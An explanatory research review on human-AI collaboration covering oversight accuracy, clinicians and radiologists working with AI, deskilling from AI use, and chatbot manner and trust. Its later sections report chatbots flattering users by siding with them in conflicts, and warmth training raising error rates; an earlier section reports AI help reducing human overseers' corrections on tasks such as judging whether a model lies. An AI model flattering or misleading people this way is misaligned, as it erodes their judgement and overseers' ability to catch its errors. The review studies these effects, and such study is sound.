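AI agents carried out the 2026 analysis, from searching for papers to extracting the numbers, and can update it as new studies appear. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. A second agent, built on another company's model, rechecked the figures from 30 papers and found no errors in the averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. These results are encouraging, but the samples were small, and Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that models from different companies may make similar mistakes.

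### Help that removes useful corrections

Xu and colleagues found that routing questions between people and GPT-5-mini barely improved on the AI alone. They also tried to help people with the questions on which the AI was least confident, by showing them its two most likely answers with short explanations. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%, but most of the improvement came from copying correct answers that the AI could have given without them. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI got right and by only 5.3 points on those it got wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. People tended to fix on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right.

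Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, ran a larger test with 3,957 items. The tasks included judging whether a model was lying and whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people. Three people judged each item in each of three conditions, and their most common answer was used as the human answer.

The test favoured human involvement because the researchers chose tasks on which their screening model scored below 70%. Without help, people were right on 62.5% of items and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet on 65.3%. People were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of items, so someone who always chose the correct answer when either had it would have scored 78.0%.

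In one condition, people saw Sonnet's three most likely answers in random order, each with a reason. Their accuracy on the items that Sonnet got wrong when working alone fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. In the other, Google's Gemini divided the task into parts and suggested answers to the parts it was confident about. This raised people's overall accuracy from 62.5% to 64.5%, but lowered it from 36.2% to 21.8% on the items that Gemini got wrong. The table shows the Gemini results as right answers per 1,000 items.

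| Right answers per 1,000 items | People without help | People with Gemini's help |
|---|---|---|
| **Where Gemini alone was right** (634) | 493 | 565 |
| **Where Gemini alone was wrong** (366) | 132 | 80 |
| **People's total** | 625 | 645 |
| **Perfect chooser between people and Gemini** | 766 | 714 |

With help, people gained 72 right answers where Gemini was already right and lost 52 where it was wrong. Their total rose to slightly more than Gemini's 634. But an organisation that already has Gemini's answers gains nothing from the extra 72. It needs people to correct Gemini's errors, and the help reduced those corrections from 132 to 80. Help can therefore make people less useful as overseers even when it raises their overall accuracy.

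Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison does not show that the help caused these changes. The assisting models also had no web search, while the models tested alone could use it on two of the eight sets of items. Still, the same pattern appeared with both kinds of help, and Xu and colleagues had found a similar one.

Researchers have proposed several design remedies, including collecting people's answers before they see any advice. Collecting answers first does not solve the problem by itself, because someone still has to decide when to use them. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and human-model pairings. Even when they used hindsight to pick the best rule for each combination, the result averaged 0.3 points below the better partner alone.

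### Physicians with language models

The participants in those two studies were mostly laypeople, but medical studies have tested professionals. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). All could use their usual reference works, and half could also use GPT-4, a model that is now several generations old. Graders who did not know which group a physician was in awarded points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

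The physicians' median score was 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians started 18 points behind the AI and closed the gap by only two. The people judging hotel reviews also started 18 points behind, but they closed the gap by 14. All the physicians whose chat transcripts survived had used the AI, so they had not just ignored it.

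GPT-4's lead is uncertain because it comes from three runs on six cases. The researchers had also refined the instructions they gave it, while the physicians wrote their own. Clinicians had already examined each patient and summarised the facts, so the trial did not test whether GPT-4 could gather them. Goh and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-4 should diagnose patients without a physician.

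Later trials found more benefit for physicians but still no clear advantage over AI alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians answered questions about how to treat patients, and those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), the physicians with GPT-4 also took longer and did not outperform GPT-4 alone. The same paper describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues that tested AI as a first and as a second opinion. Both improved physicians' diagnoses, but the trial did not show that physicians with AI did better than AI alone.

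*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025; 2026 version) reports a test with more realistic cases, taken from messages in which physicians had asked specialists for advice. The cases had the information gaps and distractions that writers of exam questions remove. Each of 101 general physicians wrote plans for six patients, two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. The researchers scored the plans against specialists' ratings of thousands of possible actions, giving more weight to errors that could cause serious harm.

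Physicians did better with GPT-5.4 than without AI, but scored below many AI systems working alone. Those who used the chatbot averaged fewer than two rounds of messages with it per case, and they often left its good recommendations out of their plans. Wu and colleagues calculate that adding those recommendations would have produced better plans than either the physicians' or the AI's, so the physicians evidently had something to contribute. However, the calculation adds only the advice that specialists had judged good, so its result is closer to the perfect chooser's score than to what a physician could be sure of achieving.

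Physicians who leave out good advice and laypeople who copy bad advice make opposite mistakes, but both perform worse than the AI, so a negative g doesn't show which mistake they made. Encouraging more trust in the AI might have helped the physicians in the trial by Wu and colleagues, but it would probably have made things worse in Shi and colleagues' study. Physicians can also follow AI advice too readily. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, even when the AI showed them a visual explanation.

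### Radiologists and their overrides

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) summarises the MASAI trial in Sweden, in which 105,934 women had breast scans read either with AI support or by the standard method of two readings. With AI support, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, and their reading workload was 44% lower, with no increase in the share of healthy women wrongly flagged. This is strong evidence of augmentation, meaning that radiologists do better with AI than without it. The trial cannot show complementarity, which would also require the combination to outperform AI alone, because no group had its scans read only by AI.

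*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) examines how 389 radiologists in a large American hospital system used an AI system that checks for blood clots in the lungs, across 117,063 scans. Radiologists agreed with the AI in 97% of the cases where it found no clot. They rejected 30% of the clots it reported in the first year, but only 12% by the second. Years later, some radiologists still rejected half of these findings, while others accepted nearly all of them.

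The fall in rejections from 30% to 12% could mean that radiologists learned when the AI was right, or that they stopped questioning it. Suppose 88% of its findings are right. Radiologists who reject only the 12% that are wrong make no mistakes on these scans, while those who reject 12% at random are right only 79% of the time. Patients' death rates stayed roughly the same after the hospitals introduced the AI, which is evidence against a large effect in either direction, but there could still be smaller ones.

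A more direct way to judge the radiologists' contribution is to check how often their overrides are right. On a yes-or-no question, a person is more accurate than the AI alone only if more than half of their overrides are right, because their other answers are the same as the AI's.

That threshold treats all errors as equal, but errors about blood clots are not equally harmful. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues note that more than 30% of patients with an untreated clot die, compared with fewer than 10% of those who receive appropriate treatment. If missing a clot does ten times as much harm as treating one that is not there, a radiologist who rejects the AI's clot findings must be right more than about 91% of the time to do more good than harm. A radiologist who diagnoses clots where the AI found none needs to be right only about 9% of the time. The same radiologist could therefore do good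 by adding diagnoses and harm by rejecting the AI's.

The study provides little evidence on whether the radiologist or the AI was right when they disagreed. Some patients had another scan within 30 days. Where the radiologist had originally diagnosed a clot that the AI did not report, 54% of these later scans showed no clot according to both radiologist and AI. The radiologist may have been wrong the first time, or treatment may have dissolved the clot. Patients who return for another scan are also unlikely to be typical.

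### What a comparison of accuracy leaves out

A clinician may be worth having even if the AI's diagnoses are better, partly because the clinician can supply information the AI would otherwise lack. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, everyone worked from the same written summary, but in a clinic someone has to notice that a patient seems confused, or remember that the nearest scanner is out of order. A clinician can pass such facts to the AI instead of overruling it, but the AI's advice can then depend on how the clinician describes the case. Wu and colleagues found that every model they tested did worse when they altered details that should not have affected the model's recommendations.

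Rare but catastrophic errors are another reason to keep a human check, since preventing one death may be worth many minor mistakes. Across the systems in Wu and colleagues' main comparison, following the recommendations directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, compared with 37% for doing nothing. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend an important test. A physician can see a dangerous dose in a recommendation, but can catch an omission only by thinking of what is missing. A human check may therefore offer less protection from severe errors than people expect.

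Accountability is also easier to assign when a clinician decides. Sánchez writes that a licensed clinician can be held responsible for their own reasoning, while responsibility for an AI system's output is spread among its developers, the organisations that deploy it and its users. But accountability does not require a clinician to make the final decision on every diagnosis, because a hospital could accept responsibility for choosing and monitoring the system. If it instead adds a clinician who makes the results worse, accountability is clearer but patients' health suffers.

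A patient can refuse an operation even when an AI correctly predicts that it offers the best chance of survival. Some patients will want a person to make the diagnosis, while others will prefer the AI if it has the better record, as participants did in the data that Pezzo and Beckstead reanalysed. A clinician can explain the options and respect the patient's choice without overruling the AI's predictions. Hospitals could therefore keep clinicians in these roles whatever the evidence shows about their overrides.

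### Finding out whether overrides help

A hospital could measure the value of overrides without leaving any patient to an unsupervised AI. It would record the AI's answer in every case and let clinicians decide as usual. Specialists who did not know whose answer was whose would then use later tests to judge the cases where the AI and the clinicians disagreed. If 65 of 100 overrides were right, chance alone would be unlikely to explain a share that far above half. Collecting 100 overrides would take about 830 positive findings from the AI if clinicians rejected 12% of them.

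The result would apply only to that system. An upgrade might correct the errors that clinicians used to catch, so the hospital would need to repeat the exercise after each one. It would also need to count overrides in each direction separately and give more weight to the most harmful errors. Severe errors would take much longer to study. If one occurred in every 10,000 cases, even the 117,063 scans in the clot study would contain only about 12.

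It is harder to find out which individuals should have the power to overrule the AI. The radiologists in that study each read about ten of these scans a month. If the AI reported a clot in one scan in ten, a typical radiologist would overrule it about four times a year and need more than 20 years to reach 100 overrides. A hospital could learn fairly quickly whether its radiologists help as a group, but it would have to judge individuals in some other way, such as testing them on old scans with known answers.

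## Does using AI weaken people's own abilities?

Some people fear that using AI weakens users' skills. Research on this question often treats three different outcomes as one: losing a skill, failing to learn one, and giving up sooner.

People may do poorly without AI because they have lost a skill, never fully learned it, or give up too soon. Suppose a programmer's AI assistant is unavailable for a day and she solves only half of a set of problems. She may have solved 70% of such problems before she started using the assistant. She may have learned to program with it and never done better than half, while classmates who learned without it now solve 70%. Or she may be able to solve 70% but abandon the hard ones after a minute. To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs her score from before she used AI, a comparison group that learned without it, and a record of how long she spent on each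 problem.

### Experienced doctors in Poland

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance at this is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and worked at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres installed an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen. From then on, whether the system was on during an examination depended on the date.

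In the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. In the three months after, they found adenomas in 145 of the 648 examinations done with the AI switched off, or 22.4%. A drop this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

The weakness is that other things besides the AI changed between the two periods the study compares. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those with the AI on, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the extra patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not report how long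 doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could strongly affect what they found.

With the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, compared with 28.4% unaided before the AI was introduced. An earlier trial had found that this system raised detection by about a fifth, which would have taken the original rate to about 34%. A change in patients or workload would explain why detection was low both with and without the AI after its introduction. Deskilling could also explain it if the doctors had stopped searching the bowel thoroughly, because the AI can mark only what the camera shows.

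The detection rate fell most at the two centres where it had been highest. Better doctors have more skill to lose, but an unusually high rate also tends to fall back toward the average by chance. Advanced adenomas matter most for preventing cancer, and the number found per examination did not change.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the study, suggest that the doctors had reallocated their skill. When a tool reliably spots growths, doctors may watch each frame less closely and spend more effort on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. On this view, the change is unsafe only if hospitals let the unaided skill disappear. This is a conjecture, because the study did not measure what the doctors attended to. In a reply printed with the letter, Budzyń and colleagues described their study as a source of hypotheses and called for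 rigorous trials.

### When the AI was taken away

A Norwegian trial reached a different result. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. Seven of the doctors had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies, and six had done more. The trial measured how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or larger (a polyp is a growth that may or may not be an adenoma).

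| Examinations in which doctors found a polyp | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Less experienced doctors** | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| **More experienced doctors** | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with the AI. After it was removed, neither group's detection rate differed clearly from its starting rate. Nearly all of the less experienced group's apparent gain, to 36.3%, disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients, who were older in the last phase.

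In the Polish study, doctors working without AI still used it on other days, while in the Norwegian study they had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may therefore be temporary. If so, it is more like complacency than a loss of skill, since a doctor who can search thoroughly again as soon as the AI is gone has kept the ability.

Another possibility is that the experienced Norwegian doctors never came to rely on the AI. They detected no more polyps with it than without it, and some doctors in the trial found its sound signal disturbing. Doctors who paid little attention to the AI would be unlikely to lose skill by using it.

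The trial also does not rule out a sizeable loss. For the experienced doctors, its margin of error runs from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two, while the Polish study's runs from a fall of 10.5 points to a fall of 1.6. A true fall of three or four points would be consistent with both studies.

Neither study offers much evidence about doctors who learn with AI from the beginning. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three doctors who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it. All six then worked without AI, and the researchers examined the first 1,000 colonoscopies each performed. The AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%. The AI-trained doctors also found more sessile lesions, which are flat and easy to miss (12.5%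 against 7.1%), and seem to have spent about a minute longer looking.

This result is the opposite of what a critic of AI training would predict, but it depends on six doctors. The 6,000 patients make each doctor's rate precise but don't show why the doctors differ. If the training made no difference, even a result in which all three AI-trained doctors beat the other three would happen one time in 20. The researchers also used existing records and did not assign the training at random.

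### Fifteen minutes with an AI

Randomised experiments avoid these problems, though so far they have mostly tested short periods of AI use. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, people worked through 12 fraction problems, ranging from simple ones such as 5/6 − 1/3 to three-step problems. Some had GPT-5 beside the problems, preloaded with the solutions, so they could get an answer just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems to do alone. People could skip any problem, and there was no penalty for wrong answers.

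The second experiment repeated this with improvements, and the third used reading questions from a college admission test. Each took about 15 minutes.

| Final three problems, all without AI | Solved after using AI | Solved after no AI | Skipped after using AI | Skipped after no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fractions, first experiment** | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| **Fractions, second experiment** | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
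| **Reading** | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the harm. The researchers left out people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with the AI could reach three by copying its answers, so more weak participants stayed in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers tested everyone before the AI was available, and the gap between the groups shrank from 17 points to six. The difference in how often the two groups skipped problems in that experiment could be due to chance.

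These results do not show that people lost a skill, since people don't forget how to add fractions in 15 minutes. The comparison group had just practised on a dozen problems and seen the solution after each mistake, while many people in the AI group had practised very little. Motivation also mattered. In both fraction experiments, about half the gap came from extra wrong answers and half from extra skipped problems. People with something to gain from a right answer might have skipped fewer.

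In the second experiment, 61% of those with the AI said they had used it mainly to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as the comparison group's 77%. The remaining 12%, who said they had not used the AI at all, solved 89%. They had worked under nearly the same conditions as the comparison group, so their higher score probably reflects existing differences between people. Such differences, rather than how people used the AI, could also explain why those who asked for answers did worse than those who asked for hints, although the groups had similar scores at the start.

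### Learning more slowly

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) studied a skill that people were still learning. They gave 124 people puzzles in which five clues fixed the order of six objects. Participants first worked alone for about eight minutes. For the next 20 minutes, some could pay points to have an AI reveal an object's position. Then all of them worked alone again. The researchers randomly varied the price to change how much people used the AI.

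Participants began by placing about two objects correctly per minute. That rate rose by 1.95 among people with no AI, by 1.66 among those for whom help was expensive, and by 1.32 among those for whom it was cheap. All three groups were equally accurate at the end, but those with cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those with no AI. This suggests that the AI slowed learning but didn't prevent it. The evidence is weak, however, because the difference in improvement between cheap help and no help could be due to chance. Also, 33 of the 82 people who could ask for help never did, which would have made any effect look smaller.

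How people used the AI seemed to matter more than how often. Those who spent more of the 20 minutes working before they asked for help improved more, while the number of requests did not predict improvement. But the researchers did not assign this behaviour either, and someone who enjoys puzzles may both work longer alone and learn more.

Liu and colleagues cite longer experiments in schools and universities. In a 2025 study by Bastani and colleagues, high school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 did worse afterwards without it. A version designed to guide students through the work reduced the harm but did not remove it, so the model's effect depended on how much of the thinking it left to the student. In an experiment by Barcaui, undergraduates who had used AI for coursework later performed worse.

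Evidence on programmers is mixed. According to Wu and colleagues, Shen and Tamkin found in 2026 that AI help can leave people worse at understanding concepts, reading code and finding bugs. Participants who used the AI in ways that kept them thinking still learned. In an earlier experiment with beginners, *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), those who had used a code generator did as well without it as those who had never used it. A week later they scored slightly higher, though this could be chance. The beginners had to modify code by hand between AI-assisted tasks, so they kept practising.

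*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 people who practised on Codeforces, a programming contest site, between 2018 and 2025. The site does not stop people from using AI, so the paper looks for signs of it in their practice records. Stronger signs of AI use were associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those linked to teams for two elite competitions. Among newer users who reached one of those competitions, a larger shift towards practice patterns that suggested AI use was associated with better performance where AI was banned.

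The paper's explanation is that some people use AI to replace practice while others use it to practice better, and that contests without AI select for the second group. This fits the experiments, but the paper infers AI use rather than measuring it directly, and talented people may improve quickly whatever they do.

### Go players after AlphaGo

Professional players of the board game Go show what can happen when experts spend years with a machine far better than they are. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, beat former world champion Lee Sedol. Players could soon study with other superhuman programs.

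Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to estimate how each move changed the player's chance of winning compared with the move KataGo would have chosen. The quality of play barely changed from 1950 to 2016, then rose sharply.

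The players also became more original, making novel moves earlier in their games. A move counted as novel if it produced a sequence that no earlier recorded game contained. Before 2016, novel moves scored 0.61 points lower than familiar ones on the researchers' index of quality. Afterwards, they scored only about 0.09 points lower.

Shin and colleagues tested in several ways whether players had simply memorised the machine's moves. About 60% of the professionals' moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these improved too. So did their replies just after an opponent departed from the machine's preferred line. By the 21st move, 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before, yet moves 21 to 50 also improved. The players could not have memorised those moves, so they must have learned something more general.

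The study has no comparison group of professionals who never saw the programs. But the programs are the most likely cause of the improvement, because it came suddenly after decades with little change. The analysis covers only the first 60 moves of each game, so it cannot show whether players also improved later in the game.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Go players had to work out for themselves what the programs had learned. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract such knowledge from AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, and teach it to people.

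Researchers searched the internal activity of AlphaZero, a chess-playing AI, for patterns that might represent chess ideas. They kept an idea only if another AI could learn it from examples and it contained something absent from human games. For each remaining idea, they chose positions that illustrated it and paired them with AlphaZero's solutions. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to find the best moves before and after studying AlphaZero's lines of play.

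| Grandmaster | Score before study | Score after study |
|---|---|---|
| **First** | 0% | 42% |
| **Second** | 33% | 58% |
| **Third** | 25% | 42% |
| **Fourth** | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, but the study seems to have had no control group, so practice with this kind of puzzle could account for some of the gain. A later version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), calls the human study preliminary. The study shows that the best players in the world may still have something to learn from a machine's reasoning. It does not show whether the new ideas help them win games.

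### What the players did differently

Professional players who study with a program keep practising, because they still play tournament games without it and make every decision themselves. The people who asked GPT-5 for answers to fraction problems made almost none of the decisions they would later have to make alone.

Go players also get immediate feedback, because they can choose a move and then see how a stronger program rates it. A doctor working without AI does not usually learn which adenomas they missed. In the fraction experiments, people saw the solution only after a wrong answer, so those who copied right answers missed most of the feedback as well as the practice. An AI that marks growths during training may give feedback more like a Go program does, because a trainee who looks first can then see whether they missed anything.

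A third difference is that the players studied how the machine reached its choices. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), an earlier study of Go, found that observing an AI's reasoning seemed to improve human decisions. The grandmasters likewise studied AlphaZero's continuations, which show what a move is meant to achieve. The AI in the logic puzzles revealed an object's position without giving a reason.

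Because their income depends on how well they play unaided, professionals also have a strong motive to learn, which an office worker who will always have the AI lacks. Lee Sedol said the match "made me realize that I must study Go more", and few people would feel the same need to study after using software that writes their reports. No study has varied practice, feedback, reasons and motive separately, so nobody knows how much each contributed. But using a superhuman machine clearly doesn't have to weaken people's abilities, at least if they keep doing the task themselves.

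### From fifteen minutes to several years

Short experiments are good evidence that people learn less when an AI does their practice for them, but they provide little evidence of how large the effect becomes with years of use.

Liu and colleagues tested people only immediately after a session with an AI, and they acknowledge that they do not know whether the drop in unaided performance lasts for hours or builds up over months. Suppose each session lowers a person's unaided score by six points. If the person fully recovers overnight, a year of daily use does no lasting harm. If 1% of each drop remains, 250 working days of use would lower their score by 15 points. A test right after the first session would give the same result in both cases.

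Longer use could also be less harmful than the experiments suggest. People may have skipped more problems for a few minutes because they were annoyed at suddenly losing the AI. Over months, they may learn when to ask for a hint instead of an answer. And a skill that someone has practised for 20 years may be much harder to lose than one they are still learning, but short experiments with beginners cannot show this.

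*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that companies can observe what millions of people do with AI but not what those people could do without it. Controlled studies can measure unaided ability, but only in small groups. The paper raises the concern that existing measurements would not detect it if AI were eroding learning on a large scale, though it does not claim that this is happening.

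Go is an exception because professionals play in public without help, and every move is recorded. Most occupations produce no such record. For example, a firm whose staff always write with AI can't tell from their work how well they write alone.

### Withdrawing AI after long use

A colonoscopy trial could distinguish between the possibilities. Hospitals that plan to buy an AI system often cannot install it everywhere at once, so they could draw lots to decide which departments get it first. Before it arrives, every doctor and trainee would search the same set of recorded examinations, in which a panel of specialists had already located the growths. This would give each person a starting score that is unaffected by the changes in patients and workload that complicate the Polish study.

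Some departments would then use the AI every working day, some four days out of five, and some not at all. After two years, the researchers would take it away from everyone for a month. They would test people on new recordings of equal difficulty on the first day and at the end of that month.

If experienced doctors who used the AI did worse on the first day but recovered within the month, they had kept the skill but stopped paying attention. If they still scored below both their own starting level and the doctors without AI, they had lost some of the skill. Trainees who improved more slowly than those without AI would have failed to learn it. The researchers would also measure how long people searched each recording before moving on, to see whether they gave up sooner.

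Recordings do not test how well a doctor steers the camera, so the trial should also count the adenomas that doctors find in real patients during that month. To detect a difference as large as the Polish one, the trial would need at least 800 unaided examinations in each group, and more in practice, because results from the same doctor's patients are not independent.

The departments that switch the AI off one day in five would test regular practice without the machine, a remedy that both Bainbridge and van de Sande and colleagues recommend. If doctors in these departments kept their skill and those who used the AI every day did not, hospitals would know that preserving it means giving up roughly what the AI would have added to a fifth of their examinations.

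## Does a chatbot's manner earn more trust than its accuracy warrants?

People who cannot do a task often cannot judge whether an AI's answer to it is right, but they can still judge how the answer sounds. Fluent writing, a lack of hesitation, a warm greeting or agreement with the user can raise trust above what accuracy warrants if it makes people trust an answer more but is just as common in wrong answers as in right ones.

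A human adviser who doesn't know the answer will often hesitate, which gives the listener some warning, but a language model can write a wrong answer as smoothly as a right one. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites experiments in which users tended to trust answers that contained references, even when the references were fabricated or irrelevant. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) cites work in which people looking up information noticed whether a chatbot's replies were consistent but were less sensitive to whether they were correct.

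### How user approval can reward manner

Developers often use people's ratings to train chatbots. They usually train a second model, called a preference model, to predict which answers people will prefer, then reward the chatbot for answers that the preference model scores highly (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026, *Who's in Charge?*). If people prefer answers that agree with them, this training can make the chatbot sycophantic.

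The problem is worst for questions that raters cannot check. Suppose a rater compares a plain right answer with a warm wrong one. If the rater can check the facts, they choose the right answer. If not, they choose the warm one 60% of the time. Let c be the share of questions they can check. The right answer then wins with probability

c + 0.4(1 − c)

which is more than half only if c is above 1/6. A rater who can check a quarter of the questions prefers the right answer 55% of the time, but one who can check a tenth prefers it only 46% of the time. Training on the second rater's choices would reward warm errors, and adding more raters like them would not help.

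Developers can reduce this problem by hiring experts as raters or using questions with known answers. Neither helps much with questions of personal judgment, such as whether someone was right to skip their sister's wedding.

### Advice that takes the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had decided that every one of these writers was in the wrong, but on average the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. The models included GPT-4o and others that companies have since replaced, so current models may do better or worse.

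The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 804 people imagined being in a conflict and read an AI reply that either backed them or told them they were wrong. In another, 800 people talked with a chatbot about a real conflict from their past. The researchers had set up the chatbot to be either sycophantic or not. The table shows how much the sycophantic version changed people's ratings, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

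| Effect of the sycophantic version | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| **Belief that they were in the right** | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| **Willingness to repair the relationship** | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| **Trust in the AI's competence** | +0.47 | +0.43 |
| **Trust in the AI's integrity** | +0.61 | +0.45 |
| **Willingness to use it again** | +0.83 | +0.61 |

In the imagined conflicts, people therefore placed more trust in the adviser that contradicted the forum's verdict. In the real conflicts, nobody had established who was right, so the extra trust may sometimes have been deserved.

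Agreement mattered more than tone. Cheng and colleagues also varied whether the replies to the imagined conflicts sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like, but the tone changed neither people's belief that they were right nor their willingness to make amends. In the third experiment, they told some of the 801 participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. People trusted the reply less if they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. So if users say they don't really trust a chatbot, that is weak evidence that it doesn't influence them.

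The main weakness of these experiments is that they compared an approving chatbot with a disapproving one. People may have trusted the disapproving chatbot less because it criticised them, rather than trusting the approving one more because it agreed. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as approval.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, included a neutral chatbot for comparison. In their main trial of 1,364 people, participants discussed personal topics with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot every other day for three weeks, while a control group used no chatbot. Those with the sycophantic chatbot found the conversations more helpful than those with the neutral one and were more inclined to act on its advice, but they were no more certain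 of their own views. Some of the extra conviction in Cheng and colleagues' experiments may therefore have arisen because criticism made the comparison group less certain.

Participants usually preferred asking friends and family for advice to asking the AI. This gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale (0.19 standard deviations) among users of the sycophantic chatbot than among users of the neutral one. Users of the sycophantic chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7), though they spent no less time with other people.

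In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels and chose one to continue with. More than half (54.6%) chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected from an even split. People who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

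This suggests that some users of sycophantic chatbots know they are choosing comfort over an impartial opinion. Their trust may be well calibrated, because they trust the chatbot to make them feel understood and it does. The danger is greater for people who mistake agreement for impartiality, as many of Cheng and colleagues' participants did when they described the sycophantic AI as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

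### Warmth and expressions of doubt

Making a chatbot friendlier can make it less accurate. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that training models to be warm raised their rate of wrong answers by an average of 7.43 percentage points in tests on trivia, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medical questions. People who trusted the warmer versions more would be putting more trust in models that were, on average, less accurate.

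Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people trust warm chatbots more. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six difficult factual questions, each with four possible answers. A chatbot suggested an answer to each question and got three wrong. For some participants it used emojis and began with "Amazing question!", while for others it gave the same information in a neutral tone. All participants could search the web.

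People agreed with the warm chatbot's wrong answers more often than with the neutral one's. Warmth did not detectably change how often they checked its answers or how many questions they got right. Each question had four options, so some people may have replaced their own wrong answer with the chatbot's, which would not change their score. Checking depended mostly on the person, with some participants checking every answer and others checking none.

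The same researchers found no such effect of warmth in a second experiment, *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026). They told 407 people about an invented city that was planning a flood barrier and showed them experts' advice to set aside money for its risks. An AI assistant then argued that the experts had exaggerated. It used the same arguments in every version, but the researchers varied whether it was warm and whether it related the arguments to the person's job or hobbies.

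The plain version was the most persuasive, lowering people's confidence in the experts by about seven points more on a 100-point scale than the version that was only warm. Neither warmth nor personal references detectably changed people's trust in the assistant or their decisions about the budget. But with all four versions, between 54% and 60% of the people who had first accepted the experts' budget rejected it after the conversation. The scenario had no right answer, so the experiment can't show whether their decisions got worse.

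One reason for the different results may be that chatbots are already friendly. Participants rated even the neutral assistants 4.5 out of 7 for warmth on average, so emojis and compliments may have added little. Praise may also have made the assistant seem less competent at a serious task. The evidence that agreement raises trust is stronger than the evidence that warmth does.

Expressing doubt lowers people's trust in a chatbot. In a 2024 experiment that Yazan and colleagues cite, people trusted an AI search engine less, and agreed with it less often, when it said in the first person that it was unsure. But lower trust is an improvement only if the chatbot expresses doubt mainly when it is wrong.

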